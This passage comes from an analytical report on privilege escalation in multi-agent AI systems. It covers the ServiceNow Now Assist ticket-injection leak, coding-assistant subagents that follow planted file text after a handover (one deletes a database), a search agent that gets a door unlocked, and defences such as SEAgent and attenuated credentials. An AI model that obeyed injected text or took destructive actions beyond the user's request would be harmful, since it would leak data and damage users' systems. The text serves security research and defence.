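| Ordinary user | Cannot open the restricted ticket or edit any record | Can get records edited, but cannot open the restricted ticket |
| Administrator | Can open the restricted ticket, but cannot copy it into another | Can open the restricted ticket and have it copied into the attacker's |

Costello reports testing only the last combination. The results for the other three follow from the agents' tools and the platform's access rules. Only the last combination leaks the restricted ticket to the attacker, so taking away either the administrator's rights or the record editor's tools would have prevented the leak.

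The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar division of tools between agents that read and agents that act. But agent discovery let the ticket-reading agent call on one that could change records, which gave it much more authority than its own tools did.

### Why the administrator's rights helped the attacker

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) explains that an agent runs by default with the rights of the user who invokes it. This rule, also described in the Android example, normally stops people from gaining extra access through an agent.

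In Costello's test, the rule had the opposite effect. The platform treated the administrator as the requester because the administrator had started the conversation, but the ordinary user had written the instructions that the agents followed. Those instructions therefore ran with the administrator's rights, although the administrator had never seen or approved them.

The platform's access control lists could not prevent this. They determine who may invoke an agent, not what it may do afterwards. When one agent calls another, the platform checks whether the called agent's list permits the identity that the calling agent runs under. Here the calling agent ran as the administrator, who was allowed to use both agents. As with Hardy's compiler, every check could pass because none of them tested who had chosen the action.

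ServiceNow also lets a company give an agent its own account with fixed roles, called an AI user. This could have helped if the record editor's account had been unable to open the restricted ticket, even though an administrator started the conversation. However, ServiceNow suggests AI users mainly for agents that need more rights than the people who invoke them. Letting an ordinary employee start such an agent creates the conditions for a more familiar kind of confused deputy.

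Alternatively, the platform could limit the agents to the rights that the administrator and the ticket's author share. The author could not open the restricted ticket, so under this limit the agents could not have copied it. But the limit would also stop the agents from comparing a new ticket with similar tickets from other employees, which is a normal way to find a solution. The platform would also have to apply the limit whenever an agent read someone else's text, including text quoted in a longer document.

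### ServiceNow's response

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. It did not change the defaults in response but updated its documentation, which, according to The Hacker News, now states the risks more clearly. Costello agreed that the behaviour was not a bug in the AI but was expected under certain default settings.

They disagreed more about how much the customer should have to do than about how the software worked. Agent discovery is meant to let agents recruit each other, and a customer who wants the feature has to accept some risk. That is a reasonable defence of offering discovery, but a weaker one of automatically putting every agent on a chat assistant in one team, because ServiceNow could have offered the feature and still asked customers to choose the members. Clearer documentation helps administrators who read it, but a default also affects companies where nobody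 has considered which agents should be in the team.

### Supervised tools and separate teams

AppOmni recommends supervised mode for tools that can read or change records or send emails. In this mode, a person has to approve each action before it happens. In Costello's test, the administrator could have refused to let the record editor copy the restricted text.

Approving an agent's actions takes time, and companies buy agents partly to avoid such work. The person approving them also has to notice that something is wrong. The administrator had asked for help with the attacker's ticket, so a request to update that ticket might have looked normal, especially if the approval message did not show the new text or its source. Someone who approves dozens of harmless updates a day may stop reading them carefully.

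Supervision can also fail for reasons unrelated to the person's judgement. One system property makes workflows run autonomously, even if some of their tools are supposed to wait for approval. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) lists it as off by default, and AppOmni advises leaving it off. Supervision also fails if an attacker can approve actions under someone else's name. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* describes a separate flaw that could have allowed such impersonation. ServiceNow fixed it for most customers on its own servers in October 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before then.

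AppOmni also recommends separate teams, each with only the agents its task requires. If the ticket reader and the record editor are in different teams, the Orchestrator cannot find the editor for the reader. This separation does not depend on a model recognising the planted text or an administrator checking every request.

But separate teams give up some of the convenience of agent discovery. A person whose task needs agents from two teams may have to make two requests, or the company may have to build a workflow for it. Some tasks also need a risky combination of abilities within one team. For example, agents that resolve tickets have to read what employees write and usually have to update records too. AppOmni acknowledges that separation limits the damage to what the team's agents can do, but does not eliminate it. Someone also has to maintain the separation, because newly published agents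 join the default team automatically.

For Now Assist, separate teams seem the better starting point, with supervision for any powerful tools that still share a team with agents that read untrusted text. This judgement is based on how the platform works, not on measurements. AppOmni does not report repeating its attack with these settings changed, so it provides no evidence comparable to the controlled tests of SEAgent, a defence discussed later.

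It also recommends monitoring agents for actions that do not fit the original task. A request to categorise one ticket should not normally lead an agent to open another ticket and copy its contents. Monitoring still allows useful handovers, but if it only raises an alert, the attacker may have read the information before anyone responds. It also has to distinguish attacks from unusual but legitimate ways of solving a problem.

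### What ServiceNow changed later

By December 2025, ServiceNow had introduced role masking, which limits the rights an agent inherits from a user. An administrator approves a list of roles for the agent. According to ServiceNow's *role masking*, the agent then gets only the roles on this list that the user who invoked it also holds.

This is the intersection rule from the Android example, and it is stricter than using the invoking user's rights alone. It should prevent the record editor from making someone an administrator if the editor's approved roles do not allow this. It might not prevent the leak in Costello's main test, because an agent that edits tickets needs a role that lets it read and change them. If that role also covers the restricted ticket, the agent can still copy the text.

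Role masking is on by default. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warns that without it, agents inherit all the roles of the invoking user, which may increase the risk of privilege escalation and accidental data exposure. The company now treats inheriting every role as a risk, although it had called the behaviour in Costello's report intended. Administrators with the necessary access can still allow all roles for a particular agent, according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*. Role masking does not apply to agents that run as AI users.

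ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* (2025) describe a later update that makes newly activated installations deny access to agents unless a rule allows it. Earlier releases allowed access by default. The notes mention only new installations, so existing customers may have kept the old default. The change would not have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator in his test was supposed to have access to both agents.

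ServiceNow kept recruitment between agents. The update that introduced role masking also gave the Orchestrator new instructions, including a mode for when an agent needs another agent's help during its work. The release notes contain no mention of ending automatic teams.

AppOmni wrote that ServiceNow had removed the record editor, called "Record management AI agent", after the impersonation flaw. But a list that ServiceNow (2026) updated in August includes an agent with that name that can fetch, update and create records. The list does not show the agent's approved roles or which of its tools need a person's approval, so it may be a more restricted replacement.

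## Coding assistants, 2026: text gains authority when a task is handed on

Costello's planted ticket worked because an agent mistook text in a record for an instruction. AI companies try to prevent this by training their models to give text more or less weight depending on its source. But in many coding assistants, text from an untrusted file can gain weight when one agent hands a task to another. *When Context Gets Root*, an August 2026 preprint by He, Chen and colleagues, tested six coding assistants and found this weakness in all of them.

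### Who may direct an agent

The harness marks which parts of a model's input come from the company that runs the agent, from the user or from a file. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full rights, because a stranger's text could direct a model just as its owner's could. They proposed training models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

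OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, ranks system text above the user's messages and puts tool output, which includes files and web pages, last. By default, the model is not meant to follow instructions in tool output. Anthropic ranks sources similarly but less strictly. OpenAI calls the ranks "levels of authority", but "instruction level" avoids confusion with the authority that an agent has through other agents.

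Instruction levels are a second kind of permission, which determines who may direct an agent rather than what it may do. They are less dependable than ordinary permissions because a model has only a trained tendency to respect them. In earlier studies cited by He and colleagues, models did worse when instructions at different levels conflicted.

### How a sentence rises a level

When a coding assistant's main agent delegates part of its work to a subagent, it writes a message describing the task. The harness then opens a new conversation for the subagent and puts the message where a user's request normally goes, although no person wrote it.

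AI companies label text in different ways, so He and colleagues reduce the labels to three levels:

tool < user < system

The top level is called "system-effective" because it covers any text that the harness places above ordinary user messages, including both the assistant's core rules and the standing instructions of a specialised subagent.

They then compare two levels for the same text. Its origin level is the level it has when it first enters the agent, and never changes. Its assigned level is the one the harness gives it in a particular conversation. The text has escalated if its assigned level is higher than its origin level.

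Suppose that a project's style notes contain the sentence "Write dates with the day first."

| What happens to the sentence | Origin level | Assigned level | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main agent reads it in the style notes | Tool | Tool | No |
| The main agent reads it there and includes it in a subagent's task | Tool | User | Yes |
| The main agent reads it there and saves it in a subagent's standing instructions | Tool | System | Yes |
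| The user types it, and the main agent includes it in a subagent's task | User | User | No |

The sentence in the subagent's task has the same wording and label whether it came from the user or from the file. The escalation is harmless here, since the user probably wants the project's usual date style. It becomes dangerous when the sentence is an instruction the user would not want followed, and an agent follows it because of its higher authority level.

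The origin level depends on how the text enters the agent, not on where it is stored. Many projects keep standing instructions for coding assistants in a file named AGENTS.md. OpenAI's Codex loads this file at the user level, while Kimi and OpenCode load it at the system level. Anyone who can edit the file therefore starts at a high level and doesn't need to escalate. The tests by He and colleagues excluded this shortcut, so all the attacker's text began at the tool level.

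Attackers have also tried to fake a higher level of authority by imitating the harness's markers inside a file. In an escalation, the harness itself applies the higher label, so the attacker doesn't need to forge one. He et al. therefore treat escalation as different from prompt injection. But by the definition in Siu et al., the attack still begins with a prompt injection, because the main agent lets a stranger's file determine what it delegates.

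The handover can matter even when the subagent has the same tools and permissions as the agent that passes it the task. In OpenAI's multi-agent service for programmers, for example, all the agents working on a request share the same tools. The attack at ServiceNow, by contrast, relied on a planted ticket to bring in an agent with more abilities.

### The same request, refused and carried out

He and colleagues first compared two ways of giving the same request to Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model. The request was to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the user's computer, as the server's readable code made clear.

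When the main agent found the request in a project file, it inspected the server, recognised the danger and refused. In the other version, the main agent passed the request to a subagent that used the same model. The subagent received the request as a user message and started the server.

The two versions differed in context as well as label, because the subagent began a new conversation without the file that had prompted the request. The paper doesn't report a test that puts the same sentence in two otherwise identical conversations, once as tool output and once as a user message, so it is uncertain how much of the effect comes from the label. This uncertainty matters less for the assistant's security, because a real handover changes both the label and the context.

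### Six assistants and thirteen objectives

The main experiments covered Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode, each with one model. In every test, the agent had to set up and start a simple to-do application from a project the attacker controlled. The attacker had 13 objectives, such as stealing a service's secret key, deleting a database or gaining remote control of the computer. The harmful code was always in plain text, so a model that read it had a fair chance of recognising it.

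For comparison, He and colleagues tried three known attack methods that leave the text at the tool level. Across six assistants and 13 objectives, these attacks succeeded in 16 of the 234 combinations of method, assistant and objective, and 14 of those successes involved Gemini CLI. With delegation, the attacker achieved all 13 objectives on all six assistants. Three of the assistants offer an automatic permission review, in which a model approves or blocks risky actions. This review relied on the same labels and did not prevent any of the objectives.

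"All 13" means that each objective succeeded at least once in up to ten attempts. The success rates per attempt are more informative:

| Assistant | Per attempt, no review | After escalation, no review | Per attempt, with review | After escalation, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 31.7% | 100% | 37.1% | 86.7% |
| Codex | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 61.7% | 96.2% | Not offered | Not offered |
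| Qwen Code | 61.7% | 100% | 59.1% | 100% |
| Kimi | 64.9% | 96.2% | Not offered | Not offered |
| OpenCode | 72.5% | 96.2% | Not offered | Not offered |

The paper's headline figure of 97.3 percent averages the nine results after escalation, so it excludes attempts in which the text never reached the user level. For Claude Code without review, the figures imply that the text reached that level in 13 of 41 attempts and that the attack then succeeded all 13 times, so the main agent stopped most attempts and the subagents stopped none.

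One Claude Code subagent ran a program that deleted the application's database, and only then warned the user and asked whether they had intended the deletion. Subagents in Kimi, OpenCode and Gemini CLI occasionally inspected the program first and asked for confirmation.

The assistants' rates are not directly comparable, because He and colleagues used a different approach for Claude Code, which was more likely to treat the one that worked on the others as suspicious. The comparison with the older methods is also imperfect, because the wording of the attacks changed along with the level of the text.

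### Text that reaches the system level

In a further set of tests, the attacker's text became part of a subagent's standing instructions. For the attack to work, the text first had to get into those instructions, and the subagent then had to act on it when the user later made an ordinary request.

The paper's other headline figure, 80.3 percent, is the average success rate per attempt for the second stage alone, and only for the variant in which the harmful code was in a separate file rather than in the instructions. The first stage's success rate ranged from 46.2 percent for Claude Code to 100 percent for Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. If the two stages are independent, an attack on Claude Code with permission review would succeed at both about 35 percent of the time.

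When the instructions stated the harmful behaviour openly, the attack succeeded in only 55 of 117 combinations of objective, assistant and review setting. Claude Code refused in all 26 of its combinations, while OpenCode carried out the behaviour in all 13 of its. A high instruction level therefore does not make every model obey. It seems to work best when the model has no obvious reason to look more closely.

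Text can also gain authority when an agent saves a goal or schedules a task, because the harness in some assistants later presents the saved text as a user message. He et al. tested four such features in three assistants and achieved all 13 objectives with each.

All these results assume that the attacker controls the project's files. This is realistic for someone who downloads unfamiliar code, but not for a company whose assistants work only on its own carefully reviewed projects. A developer who ran a stranger's setup program by hand would also be at risk, but the main agent often refuses to run the program, and delegation removes that protection. The study has not been peer reviewed, used only one kind of task, and provides no evidence of how often criminals use such attacks.

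### Keeping the origin attached

A harness could record the authority level of each text's source and never assign the text a higher one. Handing on a task could then lower a text's authority but not raise it, as with an app's permissions under IPC Inspection.

This would be fairly simple if agents forwarded text unchanged, but the main agent writes its own message, which may combine the user's request, a fact from a file and its own conclusions. The sentence about dates might become "use 7 October, not October 7", and a search for matching words would not connect this with the style notes. The formal definitions do not solve the problem, because He and colleagues follow one unchanged item from conversation to conversation, while Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, also count similar text but leave open how similar it has to be.

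If a cautious harness labeled the whole message by its least trusted source, as in Rajani and colleagues' model language, almost every task would reach the subagent with tool-level trust, because a coding agent has almost always read some file. A subagent that applied the ranking would then have no instruction to follow.

The harness could instead pass on the user's own words at the user level and mark the rest as written by an agent. The subagent could then compare the two and spot a task unrelated to the user's request. This would help less when the request was broad. In the experiments, for example, the agent's job was to set up an application, and running a setup program fits that description.

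OpenAI's multi-agent service already has a separate type for messages between agents, which lets software distinguish them from a person's messages. The model still needs a rule for how much weight to give messages from other agents.

Signed records can make a chain of handovers harder to falsify. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol that records who authorised the work and adds a signature for each delegation. But in these attacks the main agent did send the message, so its signature would be valid and would not show that the agent had taken the words from a stranger's file.

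Labels are also only as reliable as the software that applies them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an attacker who compromises this software could make it mislabel text. In He and colleagues' experiments, the harness presented the stranger's text as the user's even without such an attack.

### Relying less on labels

One way to avoid the rewriting problem is to pass on almost no text. In a design from *L3M* (2026), an agent that sorts bug reports sends each one, unread, to a subagent that has no access to files or the network, and asks whether the report describes a certain kind of fault. An ordinary program turns the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear". An attacker who takes over the subagent can change which of these words the main agent receives, but cannot send it an instruction. The method suits questions with a few possible answers, but would not work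 for a subagent that has to explain a fault or write code. It also fails if the main agent opens the report.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes that the harness treat every action a coding agent requests as untrusted and check it against permissions stored outside the conversation. A misleading label could still persuade the model to request something harmful, but the harness would block the action unless the stored permissions allowed it. This protects the user only if those permissions are narrow. If the user has allowed the agent to run any program, the check will approve a harmful one too.

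*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined four popular frameworks for building agents and found that three had no built-in way to confine an agent that an attacker had taken over, while the fourth offered only partial confinement.

### What vendors have done

Anthropic had described part of the problem before the paper appeared. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a delegated task looks fully authorised inside the subagent's conversation. The permission reviewer therefore checks the task before the handover, while the task is still identifiable as the main agent's choice. It also checks the subagent's actions before the results go back, but at that point it only adds a warning.

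The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the files the agent has read. This keeps planted text away from the reviewer. The reviewer can still judge whether a task fits the user's request, but it cannot tell who first suggested the task, or whether a detail came from a file or was made up by the agent. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against injection.

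He and colleagues do not discuss the check at the handover, so it is unclear how many attempts it stopped. Claude Code's success rate per attempt was slightly higher with review than without. The difference is probably due to chance, but there is no sign of a large benefit from review.

They propose no defence of their own. As of early October 2026, no vendor appears to have replied publicly, and no other team appears to have repeated their experiments.

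The closest independent evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who examined 12 assistants, including the same six. They found 1,761 candidate ways for text to move to a higher level, or to a place where it would last longer or affect more projects. With GPT-5.5, the text reached its destination in 74 percent of them, and the agent then followed it in 58 percent. The test instructions were harmless, such as adding a greeting to a reply. The study concentrated on files and settings rather than tasks passed to subagents, so it is not a replication, but it supports the view that harnesses often move text to a higher level.

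Li and colleagues reported their findings to all the developers, and new versions of Codex and Gemini CLI reduced the reported risks, though those changes may not affect delegation. Li and colleagues also want developers to publish a list of every source from which an assistant loads text and the instruction level of each. Of the 282 sources they confirmed, 183 entered at the system level, and users often had no way of knowing this.

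## Enforcing one policy across all agents: SEAgent and delegated credentials

Instruction levels protect a user only as far as the model follows them. A check outside the model can apply to every agent, whatever text the agent has read. One approach tracks information through the whole system and blocks sensitive actions that an untrusted source may have influenced. Another ties the task to the permissions the user granted and allows those permissions to be reduced each time one agent hands the task to another.

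### Mandatory access control

On most computers, the owner of a file decides who else may use it. Mandatory access control instead applies a central policy that neither the owner nor a program can relax. The military systems in the cascade problem worked this way, so a user with Top Secret clearance could not choose to share a document with someone who had no clearance. This helps with AI agents because a prompt injection cannot change the policy, even if it convinces an agent that the auditors need a customer list.

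Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built a defence called SEAgent on this principle. They define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request needs. If T is the smallest set of actions that fulfils the request, an agent escalates when it takes an action a that is not in the set:

a ∉ T

Messages to other agents count as actions, and so do the details of a tool call. An agent with permission to make payments therefore escalates its privileges if it sends the payment for the correct bill to the wrong account.

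Nobody can apply this definition directly, because T is rarely known in advance. If a user asks an agent to organise a trip, people could disagree about whether the agent needs to read her old emails. SEAgent instead looks for patterns of information flow that tend to accompany attacks. These patterns will miss some attacks and match some legitimate work.

### How a web search could open a door

Ji and colleagues demonstrated one attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to each other. A user installs a web search agent from an outside supplier. The agent has hidden instructions to ask the smart lock agent to unlock the front door before every search. The search agent cannot operate the lock, but the lock agent receives the message and unlocks the door. A search agent without hidden instructions could send the same message after reading planted text on a web page.

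To prevent this, SEAgent needs labels on all agents, tools and databases before work begins. An agent is either "trusted" or "unfiltered", which means that nobody has verified it. Tools have five labels, as in these examples from the paper:

| Tool | Acts on | Action | Sensitivity | Privacy of output | Integrity of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | External service | Read | High | Personal | Unfiltered |
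| Get product details | External service | Read | Low | General | Unfiltered |
| Pay a bill | External service | Execute | High | General | Trusted |
| Unlock a door | Physical device | Execute | High | General | Trusted |

While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each request, message, tool call and result. This graph records what has happened during the current request, whereas Gong and Qian's graph shows what access is possible. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules. Each rule describes a path, sets conditions on the labels along it, and specifies whether to block the action, allow it or ask the user.

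In the smart lock attack, the path is:

search agent → lock agent → unlock door

SEAgent blocks the call because the path begins at an unfiltered agent and ends at a highly sensitive tool, even though the lock agent is trusted and has permission to open doors.

Ji and colleagues wrote four rules for their tests. One is the rule for unfiltered agents. A second blocks moderately or highly sensitive write and execute actions after an external tool has returned unfiltered text, and a third does much the same for text from unfiltered databases. The fourth blocks the email tool after an agent has read highly sensitive personal data, which would also stop an agent from emailing a customer her own invoice.

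The rules use an asterisk for whatever lies between the source and the sensitive tool. Ji and colleagues write that this covers indirect routes, but their pseudocode compares a rule only with paths of the same length. Taken literally, this means the asterisk stands for exactly one agent, and the rule would not match a request that passes through two. The software may be more general, but anyone who adopts these rules should test them on longer chains.

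SEAgent also has to handle text that an agent remembers from an earlier request. For example, a planted search result might contain an instruction to share the user's location the next time she asks for something. SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's memory after each request, and stores past queries and tool results with their sources. Clearing only the graph would leave the instruction in memory with no record of where it came from, and keeping both forever would make every action after one old search look suspicious. When the next request arrives, a language model selects the relevant entries, and SEAgent restores their text along with the arrows to their sources.

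### Attack success and task success

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence. IsolateGPT has a central planner, gives each tool its own isolated model, and flags tool calls that are not in the plan. They used two collections of ready-made attacks: InjecAgent, with 80 tools, and AgentDojo, with 74 tools for banking, travel, Slack and office work. They also extended InjecAgent with attacks that place the injected text in a database. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

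| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: harmful action | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: data theft | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: poisoned database | 50–80% | 43–55% if the text reaches the planner, 3–6% if it reaches an isolated tool | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

These results concern single agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks through another agent, so they showed only that SEAgent stops the smart lock attack. The zeros therefore provide little evidence about confused deputy attacks, which SEAgent was partly designed to prevent.

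SEAgent was tested on API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools, to see whether it gets in the way of ordinary work. Without its memory system, SEAgent did better than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool (75 against 70 percent correct) and with three or more (68 against 63), but worse on tasks with two (71 against 79). IsolateGPT scored between 37 and 54 percent. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, 5.1 percent of those with three or more tools.

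In both cases, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would solve this. It would, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let through an instruction planted in an article.

The memory system made a bigger difference. With it, SEAgent got 50 percent of the two-tool tasks right, against 74 percent for the unprotected agent, although it did better on the other tasks. It averaged 68 percent against 73, which Ji and colleagues describe as a modest difference. It also used about a third more tokens, the units of text a model processes, and took up to 5.8 seconds per task instead of about 1.8.

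Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent with several agents, but without its labels or rules, because the benchmark gave too little detail about its tools to label them. SEAgent met 74 percent of the goals in travel planning, against 72 percent without it, and 63 percent against 52 percent in mortgage applications. It also used 32 to 39 percent fewer tokens, because its memory system kept conversations short. The test shows that the memory system can work with several agents, but it doesn't measure how often the rules would block legitimate cooperation between them.

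### What the zero depends on

Someone has to choose the labels correctly. For the tests, OpenAI's o1 model proposed the labels and people corrected them. On the 80 InjecAgent tools, the model and the human labellers agreed closely overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement), but less closely on sensitivity (0.77). The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while people rated it moderate because it could lead to a phishing site. Most of the rules would not apply to the tool at the lower rating. The labels do not change while the agents run.

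SEAgent also assumes that the tools come from a trusted supplier. If a calculator secretly sends its input to a third party, the graph shows only an ordinary use of the calculator. SEAgent does not cover agents that make harmful mistakes on their own, because it assumes that agents exceed the user's request only when an attacker prompts them to.

SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, so the policy writer has to foresee each attack. For example, the rule against injected text applies only to text from external tools, and reading a file counts as local. When He and colleagues attacked coding assistants, the stranger's instructions were in project files on the user's computer. This rule would not have stopped those attacks unless someone had labelled the file reader differently. An extra rule could cover local files, but it might also stop a coding assistant from running any code after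 it opens a file.

Rewording an attack does not help against rules that ignore wording, which is an advantage over filters that search for suspicious text. An attacker who knows the rules would look for a path that none of them covers, which ready-made attacks do not do. AgentDojo has also become less demanding. *APPA* (2026), which describes another defence, leaves out the benchmark because recent frontier models resist its attacks without protection. The unprotected agent in the SEAgent tests often failed to resist attacks, so SEAgent clearly helped there, but a zero attack success rate on AgentDojo would be little evidence that SEAgent helps a newer model.

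Ji and colleagues also measured security and usefulness on different tasks. They report how many AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but not how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completed. *SPA* (2026) reports both for a different system that controls information flow. Turning that control on reduced successful attacks from 0.4 percent to zero, and completed tasks from 53 to 29 percent. SEAgent might reduce task completion much less, but the API-Bank results can't show whether it does.

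Such losses occur partly because information-tracking software tends to overestimate how much an agent's inputs influence its actions. An arrow in SEAgent's graph shows that an agent received a text, not that the text affected its next action. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary warnings "label creep" and tests ways to remove them by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call. This makes the tracking less restrictive, but it again relies on an estimate that can be wrong.

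Even perfect tracking would leave some hard cases. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that plans an agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. In their test, a homeowner asked an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID. CaMeL followed its plan but granted access to the attacker. SEAgent's rule would prevent this if the message tool counts as external and unfiltered, but it would also refuse to grant access when the message really came from the daughter.

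If a rule requires SEAgent to ask the homeowner instead of blocking a request, the homeowner could approve the request once or allow the pattern permanently. A permanent exception takes precedence over the general rule, so an attacker could use the same route later unless the exception also specified the ID.

### Credentials that can only shrink

A delegated credential is a digital token that records what the user has granted, regardless of what the agent has read. The agent presents it when using a tool. If the agent passes part of the task to another agent, that agent gets a new token with the same rights or fewer, which is called attenuation. Attenuation resembles the intersection rule that Felt and colleagues proposed for Android, except that it starts from a grant for one task instead of an app's standing permissions.

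*DelegateGuard* (2026) sets out the rule formally. A child token may come from a parent token only if, among other conditions:

operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)

destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)

depth(child) < depth(parent)

The depth is the number of further handovers allowed. The purpose and the kinds of data also have to stay the same or become narrower. In the paper's example, an orchestrator may summarise a confidential contract and send the result to the user or to internal systems. It can give a formatting agent a token that only allows sending the result to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address, the system does not create the token.

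In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent that delegates signs the new token. The verifying software then checks every token, from the last back to the first, to confirm that the signature is valid, the rights have not grown and nobody has revoked the token. A hijacked agent can sign a token that claims extra rights, but the software will reject it.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that attenuation also needs an agreed ordering of which rights are narrower than others. Software can easily check that {read} is a subset of {read, write}, but someone has to define that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records", an example from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026). The same paper extends attenuation to budgets. An agent with $1,000 left may not give $800 to each of two subagents, even though each amount alone is within its budget.

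### The invoice and the payment

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes an attack in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in her inbox. One email contains a planted instruction to make a payment. The orchestrator passes the instruction to a finance subagent, which uses its valid payment credential to carry it out. The payment service can verify that the credential is valid, but not that the user asked only for a summary.

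Suppose the rights are as follows:

| Party | Rights |
|---|---|
| User's grant for this task | Read inbox, read invoices |
| Orchestrator | Read inbox, read invoices, write invoices |
| Finance subagent | Read invoices, pay |

With a delegated credential, the finance subagent can use only the rights that appear in all three rows:

{read inbox, read invoices} ∩ {read inbox, read invoices, write invoices} ∩ {read invoices, pay} = {read invoices}

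The orchestrator never gets the right to write invoices for this task, because the user did not grant it. The finance subagent loses the right to make payments for the same reason, and it cannot read the inbox because that was never part of its job. The planted text may still convince both agents that the payment is urgent. But when the finance subagent requests it, the payment service refuses, even if nobody has recognised the injection, because the token does not include the right to make payments.

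This works only if the payment service requires the delegated token. If it also accepts the finance subagent's ordinary credential, the planted text can lead the subagent to use that credential instead, and the subagent is again acting with ambient authority.

The location of a check also affects what it can detect. Software next to the orchestrator can detect that an email prompted the payment, but it may miss a call that bypasses the orchestrator. A check at the payment service intercepts every call, but it has access only to the information that arrives with the token. *Authorization Architectures* therefore recommends checks in several places.

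### Misuse within the grant

The credential helps much less if the user asks the agents to pay the invoices. Her grant then has to include payments, and an attacker can email an invoice with his own account number. SEAgent's rules handle these cases differently, at least if they also cover paths through two agents:

| The user asks for | What the emails contain | SEAgent | Delegated credential |
|---|---|---|---|
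| A summary | A planted request for a payment | Blocks the payment | Blocks the payment |
| Payment of the invoices | Genuine invoices | Blocks the payments | Allows the payments |
| Payment of the invoices | An invoice with the attacker's account number | Blocks the payment | Allows the payment |

SEAgent blocks all three because the agents read unfiltered emails before taking a sensitive action. The credential allows everything the user granted, including paying the attacker's invoice. A narrower grant would help, such as one that covers only suppliers already on file and sets a maximum amount. The user could also approve each new payee, though she might approve a convincing fake.

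Some limits are hard to express in a token. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, with a limit of $1,500. The cheapest costs $847. The token can stop the booking agent from spending $1,600, but it would allow a $1,400 flight, even though the user asked for the cheapest.

Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. An assistant allowed to read a user's calendar, location, emails and contacts could work out a relationship that none of these sources reveals alone. *Authorization Architectures* compares ten kinds of mechanism against seven requirements. Limiting what an agent may do with combined information is the only requirement that no mechanism fully meets. Attenuation also does not stop agents from pooling their permissions, just as the intersection rule did not stop the two colluding Android apps.

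### What existing standards lack

Most of the parts needed for delegated credentials already exist. *Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, evaluates nine identity and authorisation standards against eight requirements, and none meets them all. The table shows six of the standards and the four properties that the paper treats as most important to combine.

| Standard | Rights can only shrink | Token tied to its holder | Short-lived | Check outside the model |
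|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| OAuth Token Exchange | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Macaroons | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Biscuit | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Model Context Protocol | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

OAuth is the usual way to let one online service use a person's account on another, and SPIFFE gives running programs verifiable identities. Macaroons and Biscuit are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. According to the paper, no standard specifies how to issue a token with all four properties at each handover. *Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly points out that Token Exchange can record who acted for whom but does not calculate narrower rights at each step or restrict combinations of permitted actions.

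The ratings reflect the authors' reading of the standards, and another table in the paper rates MCP differently on three of the eight requirements. The authors also work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. Still, their main conclusion agrees with *Authorization Architectures*, which found useful components but no shared vocabulary for a user's task.

The VotalAI paper includes a broker, a program that issues the tokens and checks every tool call, to show that the parts can work together. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked subagent with a broad credential could perform all 8,100 actions in the test environment, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, and a check took less than three millionths of a second.

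The contrast between 8,100 and 1.5 follows largely from the design, since one subagent received every right and the other only those for its task. The tests used no live model, and the code is not public. The tests do show that checking the tokens takes almost no time. They also confirm that an attacker who can impersonate the agent holding a token can use that token.

Standards bodies are working on several of the missing pieces. *Authorization Architectures* reports that, as of 16 August 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, had approved Token Exchange and a format for more detailed permissions. OAuth 2.1 was still a draft, which its working group planned to submit for approval in December 2026. A proposal called AIMS covered more of the problem, including delegation and audit records, than any other document, but it was an individual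 submission that no IETF working group had adopted. *InterSAGE* (2026) mentions another IETF draft, HDP, which records the human origin of a delegation but does not extend attenuation through the whole chain of agents.

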